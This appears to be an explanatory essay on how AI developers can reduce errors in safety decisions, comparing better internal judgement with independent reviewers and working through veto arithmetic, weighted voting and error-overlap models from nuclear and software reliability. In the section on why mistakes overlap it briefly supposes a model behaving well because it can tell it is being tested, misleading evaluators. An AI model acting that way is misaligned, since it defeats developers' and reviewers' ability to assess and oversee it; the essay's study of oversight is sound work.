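# Better judgement or independent checks: reducing error in AI developers' safety decisions

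## What is the difference between a better judge and a second judge?

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide, largely for themselves, whether a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release, and with what safeguards. Some of these safety decisions will be wrong. A developer can make fewer mistakes by improving the judgement of the people who decide. It can also add independent judges, who consider the same question and make different errors from the decision-makers. The two remedies work at different moments and have different weaknesses.

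In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether the company's safeguards were strong enough for a model called Astra. After several evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received the designation, and the rules called for stronger safeguards at this level.

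They could get this wrong in either direction. If they released Astra and attackers could get round the safeguards, that would be a false approval, a decision to go ahead with a model or plan that is not safe enough. If they held Astra back although the safeguards would have worked, that would be a false rejection, a decision to stop or delay a plan that is safe enough. False rejections attract less attention because nothing visibly breaks, but they also do harm. Security teams, for example, would go without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Caution that stops short of refusal also uses resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, the processing power on which models run.

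Suppose the company trains its leaders to judge such cases better. They learn how tests can mislead, keep a record of their forecasts, and ask for the case against release before they hear the case for it. If the training works, their verdict is less likely to be wrong, but when they do approve an unsafe plan, the release still goes ahead. A reviewer who comes in after the verdict, with the power to stop a release, doesn't make the leaders any less likely to be wrong but can catch their mistakes. Take a hundred unsafe plans, of which untrained leaders would approve ten. Training might reduce the ten to five. With a reviewer instead of training, the leaders would still approve ten, but the reviewer would stop some of them before they did harm. How many depends on how often the evidence that misled the leaders also misleads the reviewer.

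The remedies also affect safe plans differently. A reviewer who can only block cannot rescue a safe plan that the leaders have wrongly stopped, and will sometimes block one that they had rightly approved. Better judgement can reduce both kinds of error, provided that it is better and not just stricter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a stricter approach, in which the company has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. Such a rule prevents some false approvals but also leads to some unneeded safeguards and delays. It may well be the right rule where the harm could be catastrophic, but it does not make the company better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

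### Bias, noise and independence

A judge's errors may lean in one direction across many judgements, which is bias, or scatter between judgements of the same case, which is noise. A company that needs the revenue from a launch may read ambiguous test results as reassuring, launch after launch, which is bias. If two equally able teams reached opposite verdicts on the same results for Astra for no good reason, that would be noise. It is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether bias or noise caused it. A second reviewer from the same team can help against noise, but countering bias takes someone who does not lean the same way.

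An independent check is a judgement of the same question by someone whose errors do not follow from the first judge's errors. In everyday use, "independent" usually refers to money and employment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a condition of this kind, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes one common reason for two judges to make the same mistake, but others remain. For example, a reviewer with no shares who reads only the developer's summary of its own tests will inherit any flaw in those tests. A contract therefore cannot establish dependence, which is the degree to which a second judge is more likely to err when the first has erred.

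Hiring an outsider does not always add a second judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between outside assessors who check a developer's own work, those who test the model by methods they choose, and those who provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist who designs a better test for the developer's safety team improves the first judge, even if the biologist works for another organisation. An assessor who applies different methods and draws a separate conclusion is a full second judge. An assessor who checks the developer's own work is also a second judge, but a narrower one, because they stay within the developer's framework and may accept assumptions that an outsider starting afresh would question.

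A reviewer's power to act on a disagreement also matters. Under a veto, a plan goes ahead only if the reviewer approves it too. In an advisory review, the decision-maker may ignore the findings. For instance, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic remained free to disagree. An advisory finding prevents a false approval only if it changes the decision-maker's mind, either directly or because publishing it brings enough outside pressure. Unlike a veto, advisory review therefore relies on the judgement of the people whose mistakes it is meant to correct.

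### How a large developer decides

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing severe AI risks in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The details differ, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks show the main steps.

Developers start making these decisions well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for outside use, so a developer may have to judge the same model several times. The evidence comes mostly from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical assessment in which staff first ask whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce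 the risk to an acceptable level. Both answers require judgement. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Staff then turn the evidence into an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why, and it may cover several models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case about misalignment (models with aims that their developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This provides a second opinion, but hardly an independent one, because Anthropic trained Claude.

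Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts draft the risk report, and other staff then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only when it rests heavily on what the policy calls marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

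OpenAI has a standing internal reviewer, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group's review is advisory, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the leadership to reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, a university computer scientist, as the committee's chair and provides for company leadership to brief the committee on the evaluations behind major releases. The committee therefore hears about the evidence from the people whose decisions it oversees.

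Either remedy can enter at every step.

| Step | Ways to improve the first judge | Ways to add a second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Design better tests; teach staff how tests mislead | Let an outside team run tests of its own |
| Risk report or safety case | Require authors to say what evidence would prove them wrong | Give the full argument and its evidence to someone who did not write it |
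| Executive decision | Compare past forecasts with what happened | Require a reviewer's approval, or publish the reviewer's findings |
| Board | Appoint directors who can follow the technical evidence | Give directors a veto and a source of advice other than management |

The timing of a second judgement can matter as much as its quality. In its policy, Anthropic commits to sending a report due for full external review to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved the report. The comments can lead the company to reverse a decision or to make the next one differently, but they cannot prevent the original approval. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's.

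### Where internal review belongs

Internal review, meaning review by staff who did not write the assessment, lies between the two remedies. The reviewer is a second person and will catch slips that the authors no longer notice. But the reviewer works from the same test results, answers to the same executives, and may own shares in the same company. If staff across the organisation have persuaded themselves that a type of test is reliable, the reviewer is likely to believe it too. Internal review should therefore reduce noise more than it reduces shared bias.

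A developer can make its internal reviewers more independent. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some protection from the managers they audit, and they are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Gomez and colleagues concede that an in-house team may still raise more doubts about independence than an outside one, and they see advantages in having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. Anthropic pursues a similar aim by sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives many more people the chance to object, although all of them still work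 for Anthropic.

People who trained a model have knowledge that an outsider will struggle to match, such as which results surprised them and which tests they abandoned halfway. An outside reviewer has to discover that such facts exist before asking about them. For some mistakes, then, an informed colleague will be a better second judge than an independent outsider, and a developer that replaced its internal reviewers with outside ones would lose that advantage.

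### The distinction in political thought

Political writers faced the same choice long before AI developers did. A state can try to find better rulers, or arrange its institutions so that bad rulers do less harm. *The Federalist 51*, which James Madison published in 1788 in defence of the proposed American constitution, argues for the second course without giving up the first. If angels governed, Madison wrote, no controls on government would be necessary. Since people govern, the government must be able to control the governed and also be obliged "to control itself". Madison regarded dependence on the people as the primary control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". These set rival interests against each other to make up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives".

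Plato asked who should rule, and answered that the wise should. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) objected to the question itself. Critical Rationalism's *Who Should Decide?* (2010) summarises his argument that governments whose goodness and wisdom people can rely on are hard to find, so a society should ask instead how its institutions can keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) restates Popper's problem as how to limit both the likelihood of misrule and its consequences. For an AI developer, better judgement lowers the likelihood of a mistaken approval, and a second judge limits its consequences.

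In the passage about angels, Madison worries about motives, so a reader could conclude that a company whose leaders sincerely care about safety has less need of checks. That conclusion doesn't follow from Popper's concern about "incompetent" rulers, because a well-meaning ruler can still be wrong.

The comparison has a limit, however. As the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* recounts, Popper prized democratic institutions because they let people dismiss their rulers "without bloodshed", not because they guarantee wise policies. Dismissal comes after the bad policy, and that is good enough when a society can survive the mistake and undo it. If a released model helps someone cause a catastrophe, replacing the executives who approved it will repair very little. A developer therefore has a greater need than Popper's voters for a check that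 comes before the act.

### Good intentions and the case for both

A developer can use both remedies. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. That is a reason to want good people making the choices. The same essay proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access to a company much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR such access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with four organisations in November 2026.

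The best argument for starting with the first judge is that better judgement improves all of a developer's decisions, including the many small ones about training runs, access rights and which odd results to follow up. An outside reviewer will see at most a fraction of these. Better judgement also helps a decision-maker recognise when a reviewer's objection is right. But people with poor judgement are badly placed to notice that it is poor, or that a training course has failed to improve it, so someone else has to tell them. A reviewer's reasons can improve the first judge's judgement over time, though executives who count on a reviewer to catch their mistakes may take less care.

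Good intentions do not settle how much of each remedy a developer needs. They weaken one source of bias, the wish to profit from a risky release, but they do not reduce noise and do little to correct a mistaken belief that everyone in the company holds in good faith. Outsiders also cannot observe a developer's intentions. Anthropic gives a similar reason for using evaluators. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

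The same difficulty arises when a developer chooses caution. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may have prevented a false approval, or it may have been a false rejection, and the public cannot tell which from the company's own announcement.

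## How much error does each remedy remove if the judges err independently?

A veto stops some unsafe models but also blocks some safe ones. Whether it is worth having depends on how often each judge errs, how many of the models are unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Economists worked out the arithmetic of this trade-off for investment projects in the 1980s, and it applies to safety decisions with little change.

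### Second hurdles and second chances

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one judge rejects still goes to the other. In both, the judges err independently and tell each other only yes or no.

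Suppose each judge approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. A hierarchy then approves a good project with probability p₁² and a bad one with probability p₂². Squaring a number between zero and one makes it smaller, so the second judge reduces approvals of both good and bad projects. A polyarchy approves a good project with probability p₁(2 − p₁), the chance that the first judge approves plus the chance that the first rejects and the second approves. It approves a bad one with probability p₂(2 − p₂). Both probabilities are higher than a single judge's, so a polyarchy makes fewer false rejections and more false approvals.

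A developer whose reviewer has a veto is what *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) calls a hierarchy, because a plan goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, either approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz choose between the two by looking at the projects on which the judges disagree, since both arrangements treat all other projects alike. One approval should be enough if the disputed projects are worth doing on average, but both judges should have to approve if those projects lose money on average. A veto is therefore worth more when bad projects are common, or when the loss from a bad project is large compared with the gain from a good one.

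Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible for the economy as a whole. Sah gives examples of good ideas that a single gatekeeper might have ended. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying when it became feasible, and Xerox was the exception. Two journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, now a classic, before one of them reversed its decision. But an investor who backs a bad idea usually loses no more than the investment, while an unsafe model can harm people who had no part in the decision. This strengthens the case for the second hurdle.

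### A thousand decisions

Our example has 1,000 safety decisions, 100 of which concern unsafe models. An internal judge approves 20% of the unsafe models and rejects 10% of the safe ones. A false approval counts as 50 units of loss and a false rejection as 1. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of any developer's record. The judge makes 20 false approvals and 90 false rejections, so the total loss is 1,000 + 90 = 1,090 units.

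If training halves both of the judge's error rates, the loss also halves, to 545. Suppose instead that the developer leaves the judge untrained and adds an independent reviewer with a veto and the judge's original error rates. The reviewer lets through 20% of the 20 false approvals, which leaves 4. The reviewer also blocks 10% of the 810 safe models the judge approved, which adds 81 false rejections to the existing 90. The loss is then 371.

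| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal judge alone | 20 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Internal error rates halved | 10 | 45 | 545 |
| Original judge, plus reviewer with veto | 4 | 171 | 371 |
| Internal error rates halved, plus reviewer with veto | 2 | 130.5 | 230.5 |
| Internal error rates of 1%, no reviewer | 1 | 9 | 59 |
| Internal error rates of 1%, plus reviewer with veto | 0.2 | 98.1 | 108.1 |

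The reviewer reduces the loss by 719 units before the training and by 314.5 after it. The training reduces the loss by 545 units without a reviewer and by 140.5 with one. Each remedy makes the other less valuable because both remove some of the same false approvals. Once internal error falls to 1% of each kind, the reviewer catches too few false approvals to make up for its false rejections, and the veto raises the loss from 59 to 108.

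These results depend heavily on the 50-to-1 ratio between the losses from the two mistakes. If each mistake counted as a loss of 1 unit, the total loss would be 110 with the original judge alone, 175 with the veto, and 45 with a rule that either judge's approval is enough. At 50 to 1, the total loss under that last rule would be 1,809.

The example also slightly overstates the reviewer's value. A developer that refused all 1,000 plans would lose 900 units, less than the original judge loses by deciding case by case. Compared with refusing every plan, the reviewer saves 529 units rather than 719. That is still well above the 314.5 units the reviewer saves after the training, so better internal judgement reduces the value of review by either measure.

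Reviews also cost money and time. The reviewer sees only the 830 plans that the original judge approves, so the veto is worth adding if each review costs less than about 0.87 units. After the training, that limit falls to about 0.36 units. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add that judging in sequence delays every project that goes ahead, and that this affects hierarchies most.

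Adding more vetoes can increase the loss. A second independent reviewer with a veto would reduce it from 371 to 284, but a third would raise it to 318. If the developer instead required approval from any three of the four judges, the loss would fall to 183. Sah's general rule is to require the smallest number of approvals at which a project has a positive expected value. As the panel grows, this usually means that no member should be able to block a plan alone.

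A veto at one company also doesn't stop the others from going ahead. Sah and Stiglitz loosely describe a market economy as a polyarchy of hierarchies, because a project that one firm turns down may go ahead at another. Suppose that five AI developers consider the same unsafe plan, and that each has one judge with a 20% chance of approving it. If the judges err independently, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 67%. Adding a reviewer with a veto at one of the five reduces this only to 61%. Adding one at all five reduces it to 18%.

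### The break-even point

A veto gains something each time it stops a false approval, and loses something each time it blocks a safe plan that the internal judge had approved. Its value is therefore:

(*U* × *A* × *m* × *c*) − (*S* × *R* × *a* × *f*)

In the first bracket, *U* is the number of unsafe cases, *A* the cost of a false approval, *m* the internal miss rate (the share of unsafe models that the internal judge approves) and *c* the share of those misses that the reviewer catches. In the second, *S* is the number of safe cases, *R* the cost of a false rejection, *a* the share of safe models that the internal judge approves and *f* the reviewer's false rejection rate. *c* equals 1 − *d*, where *d* is the overlap rate. If the judges err independently, *d* equals the reviewer's ordinary miss rate of 20%, so *c* is 80%. For the original judge, this gives (100 × 50 × 0.2 × 0.8) − (900 ×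 1 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 800 − 81 = 719.

Internal training mostly affects the miss rate, *m*. As *m* falls, the first bracket shrinks in proportion, while the second grows slightly because a better judge approves more safe plans, some of which the reviewer then blocks. The brackets are equal when *m* is about 2.2%, and below that rate the veto increases the loss instead of reducing it.

The break-even point depends heavily on the other quantities. If the loss from a false approval is 5,000 units instead of 50, it falls to about 0.02%, or one unsafe model in roughly 4,400. For a judge with 1% error rates, the veto did more harm than good at the smaller loss, but at the larger one it would reduce the total loss from 5,009 units to 1,098. With the loss from a false approval back at 50 units, the original break-even point of 2.2% falls to about 0.2% if the reviewer wrongly rejects only 1% of safe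 models rather than 10%. It rises above 20% if unsafe models are rarer, at 10 in the thousand rather than 100, and the veto would then do slightly more harm than good even with the original judge.

At 5,000 units, refusing everything becomes a serious alternative, since it still loses only 900. To do better, a judge working alone would need error rates below about 0.18%, but with the reviewer, rates below about 0.8% are enough. For a developer with error rates between those two figures, releasing anything is reasonable only with the reviewer.

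A developer will rarely know which side of the break-even point it is on. To be 95% sure that its miss rate is below 2.2%, it would have to see its judge reject about 135 unsafe models in a row. Wrongly dropping the veto is also much worse than wrongly keeping it. If the developer keeps the veto when its error rates are really 1%, it loses 49 units. If it drops the veto when they are still 20% and 10%, it loses 719. On those figures, it should keep the veto unless it is at least 94% sure that its error rates have fallen to 1%.

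These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but judges can respond to each other. In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let each judge choose how promising a project must look to be approved, and found in the cases they solved that judges in a hierarchy set a lower threshold than judges in a polyarchy. A lower threshold can be sensible. Suppose the original internal judge now misses 22% of unsafe models instead of 20% and rejects 7% of safe ones instead of 10%. Without the reviewer, this would raise the loss from 1,090 to 1,163. With the reviewer, it lowers the loss from 371 to about 367, because the reviewer stops most of the extra false approvals. The lower threshold becomes dangerous if the reviewer later leaves or turns out to catch fewer unsafe models than the developer expected.

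### When one judge is better than the other

If an outside reviewer is less accurate than a well-trained internal team, the developer has to decide how much the reviewer's opinion should count. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, give the best rule for combining independent yes-or-no judgements. A judge who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of being right, and the group chooses the side with the larger total weight. The rule uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the weight is zero for a judge who is right half the time, 1.39 at 80% accuracy, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

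Under this rule, if safe and unsafe plans are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the better of two unequal judges has the greater weight and decides every disagreement. The pair is then right only as often as the better judge alone. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the pair's chance of being right as *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁, which is the better judge's own chance. Adding a reviewer who is right 89% of the time to a judge who is right 90% of the time would therefore not improve accuracy.

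The result does not hold for every group, because weaker judges can improve the decision when there are several of them. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger members alone. With suitable weights the group reaches 92.7%, because the three weaker members break the tie when the two stronger ones disagree. In a group of three with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, however, the best member should decide alone.

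Even a single weaker reviewer can be useful when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Nitzan and Paroush's full rule has two further terms, one for how common each kind of case is and one for what is at stake in each. In the thousand decisions, unsafe models are one-ninth as common as safe ones, but a mistake about them is 50 times as serious. Together, the two terms add log(50/9), or 1.71, in favour of rejection before anyone gives an opinion.

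Suppose that the internal judge is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, on safe and unsafe models alike. If both approve, their combined weight of 3.58 exceeds the required 1.71 and the plan goes ahead. If the judge approves and the reviewer objects, the judge's weight of 2.20 falls short of the 3.10 needed (the reviewer's 1.39 plus 1.71), and the plan should stop. The best rule therefore gives the weaker reviewer a veto, which reduces the loss from 590 to 352. If the judge becomes 99% accurate, its weight of 4.60 exceeds 3.10, and the reviewer's objection should no longer change the decision. The veto stops helping once the internal miss rate falls below about 4.3%. This cutoff is higher than the earlier 2.2% because this reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of safe models rather than 10%.

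If judges report how confident they are, a reviewer can become useful again even when costs are equal. A judge who is right 90% of the time will usually find some cases easier than others. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) calculate the same logarithmic weights from each judge's confidence in the case at hand instead of the judge's average record, so when two judges disagree, the more confident one decides.

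For instance, the internal judge might be 99% sure in half of all cases and 81% sure in the rest, which averages 90%. The reviewer might be 95% sure in half and 65% sure in the rest, which averages 80%. If both are as accurate as they are confident, and the cases that one finds hard are no more likely to be hard for the other, then in a quarter of cases the internal judge is 81% sure and the reviewer is 95% sure. Following the reviewer in those cases and the internal judge in all others raises the developer's accuracy from 90% to 93.5%, but the developer can't identify those cases if each gives only a yes or a no.

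The gain from adding a second independent judge depends on how well judges can tell when they are likely to be right. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, compare judges who are all right 70% of the time but differ in this ability. Some are 70% sure of every answer, and a pair of them gets only 70% right. Others know the answer in 40% of cases and guess in the rest. An independent pair of these would be right 82% of the time, because one often knows the answer in cases where the other has to guess. A developer choosing a reviewer should therefore consider this ability as well as average accuracy.

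People seem to weigh confidence in roughly this way without using a formula. In the 2021 experiment, seven groups of three students used sequences of coloured discs to judge whether a coin was fair. The groups' decisions were about as accurate as the weighted rule's would have been, although the groups weighted members' votes more equally than the rule does.

The weights are only as good as the accuracies used to set them. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that Nitzan and Paroush's result holds when the accuracies are known, and shows that under the standard frequentist approach no rule is best when they have to be estimated. Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating them from track records or from experts' ratings of one another. Safety decisions provide poor track records because a developer that releases a model may learn that approval was a mistake, but one that holds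 a model back seldom finds out whether it would have been safe. Ratings can also mislead, because colleagues who share a mistaken belief will tend to rate each other highly for holding it.

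## How often does a second judge repeat the first judge's mistake?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that an unsafe model which has fooled the internal judge is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer. Often it will be more likely. The overlap rate, *d*, is the share of the first judge's false approvals that the second judge would also approve:

*d* = (unsafe cases that both judges would approve) ÷ (unsafe cases that the first judge approves)

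In the example of 1,000 decisions, *d* was the reviewer's ordinary miss rate of 20%, so the reviewer stopped 16 of the 20 false approvals. If *d* were 60%, the reviewer would stop 8. If it were 100%, they would stop none, however good their record on other cases.

The overlap rate *d* depends only on the unsafe plans that the first judge let through. Two judges can agree on nearly every plan and still have a low *d*, because most of their agreement may be on safe plans and obviously unsafe ones.

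### Why mistakes overlap

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how likely one human error is to follow another. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, use the example of a tax return. If a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm will repeat the error, because its calculations rest entirely on the customer's data. If the customer and the firm each do the sums separately, their arithmetic errors are independent. People who check their own addition by going down the same column again will probably repeat a mistake, but they have a better chance of catching it if they go up the column. After a day's wait, redoing the arithmetic is almost like doing it for the first time, but waiting doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction, which the same reader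 is likely to misread twice.

An outside reviewer who works only from a developer's test results is likely to repeat any error in them. If a model behaved well because it could tell that it was being tested, the results will mislead everyone who reads them, and rerunning the same test is likely to produce the same error. Specialists who learned the field from the same papers may share mistaken assumptions, for example that a model lacks a capability because nobody has managed to elicit it. Friendships and a wish for further contracts can also lead a reviewer to interpret unclear results as favourably as the developer does.

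Shared evidence can make joint errors much more likely. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of miscalibrating each instrument, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician also has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which would miscalibrate all three. Even with a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the second instrument, the technician gets all three wrong about one time in a thousand.

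Judges can make the same mistake even when they share none of these things, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, two reviewers who have never met will both miss a flaw that no known test reveals.

### The nuclear handbook's formulas

Swain and Guttmann's THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) sorts dependence into five levels. The analyst chooses a level and applies its formula to *N*, the checker's error rate when working alone, to find the chance that the checker repeats an earlier error.

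| Dependence | Chance of repeating the error | If *N* is 20% | If *N* is 1% | If *N* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 24% | 6% | 5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 31% | 15% | 14% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 60% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average of certain failure and *N*. At high dependence, the checker in effect goes along with the first person half the time and judges afresh the other half. Training the checker improves only the fresh judgements, so each formula sets a minimum for *d*, however skilled the checker is. A highly dependent checker who cuts their error rate from 20% to 1% lowers *d* only from 60% to 50.5%. Moving from high to low dependence, with no gain in skill, lowers *d* from 60% to 24%.

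The handbook offers guidelines for choosing a level, but no firm rules. Dependence rises when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities, and when their tasks are close together in time or space. Analysts in doubt should pick the higher level.

These numbers are guesses. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades although nobody documented a technical basis for them. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure them, using student operators on a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the weight on certain failure ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the results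 are weak evidence about one person checking another. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For a developer, the useful part of THERP is probably the idea of a floor, not the particular values of 5%, 14% and 50%.

### When some cases are harder than others

In THERP, errors overlap because something connects the two tasks. In the 1980s, software researchers studying N-version programming found that errors can overlap even when the people who make them have no contact. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The technique is most promising if the programs fail independently.

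Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed what happens when they do not. The key idea is that inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions written without any contact both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a double failure is:

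average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate of double failures if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic setting double failures are more common than that. Dividing by the average of θ gives the overlap rate *d*, which equals the average failure rate plus the variance divided by that average. Eckhardt and Lee also gave a condition under which several versions are still better than one.

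*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that independently written versions of a program make independent errors. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions prepared independently from the same specification, and each went through a million automated tests. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, recounts that many of the versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for this program.

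Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Given their result, a second version may still be well worth having, but its benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the two failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

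Such evidence is hard to get when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. AI developers have a similar problem and far fewer cases to study. Even if a developer managed to identify 20 of its past false approvals and found that a reviewer would have made ten of them too, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from about 27% to 73%.

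### How a better first judge can raise the overlap

Suppose that 90% of unsafe cases are easy and 10% are hard. The internal judge and the reviewer each miss 10% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each judge then misses 18% of unsafe cases overall. They both miss 9% of unsafe cases (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), so *d* is 9/18, or 50%. If their errors were independent across all unsafe cases, *d* would be 18%.

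Now the developer trains its internal judge until it misses only 1% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. The internal miss rate falls from 18% to 8.9%, but *d* rises to about 82%, because the training has removed most of the mistakes that the reviewer was good at catching. The reviewer now catches false approvals in 1.6% of all unsafe cases, down from 9%. It is no worse than before, but nine-tenths of the remaining internal mistakes are on hard cases, most of which the reviewer also misses.

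Suppose the developer could instead hire a reviewer who misses 30% of the easy cases but only 20% of the hard ones. This reviewer is worse on average, with a miss rate of 29% against 18%, but has a *d* of only about 21% as a check on the trained internal judge.

| Internal judge's misses (easy / hard) | Reviewer's misses (easy / hard) | Overlap rate *d* | Unsafe cases that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
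| 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 1% / 80% | 10% / 90% | 82% | 7.3% |
| 10% / 90% | 30% / 20% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 1% / 80% | 30% / 20% | 21% | 1.9% |

Training the internal judge reduces the number of unsafe cases that pass both judges by about a fifth with the similar reviewer and by more than half with the different one. The value of better internal judgement therefore depends on the reviewer, and vice versa.

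In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalized Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. What is hard under one method may be easy under another, so each method has its own θ. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between the two θs, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative, so two judges who find different cases hard can do better together than independent judges would. This happens in the last two rows of the table, where *d* is below the reviewer's own miss rate of 29%. Swain and Guttmann also knew of negative dependence but left it out of their formulas because they thought it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant.

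A different method helps only if it does well where the first judge does badly. If the new reviewer missed 85% of the hard cases instead of 20%, *d* would be about 79%, hardly better than with the original reviewer. A developer cannot look up which cases are hard, because its own tests fail to reveal the ones that matter most. The best available guide may be the kind of evidence a reviewer uses. If the internal team relies on a standard set of capability tests, a reviewer who studies how the model behaved in months of internal use is more likely to have different blind spots than one who runs a second set of similar tests.

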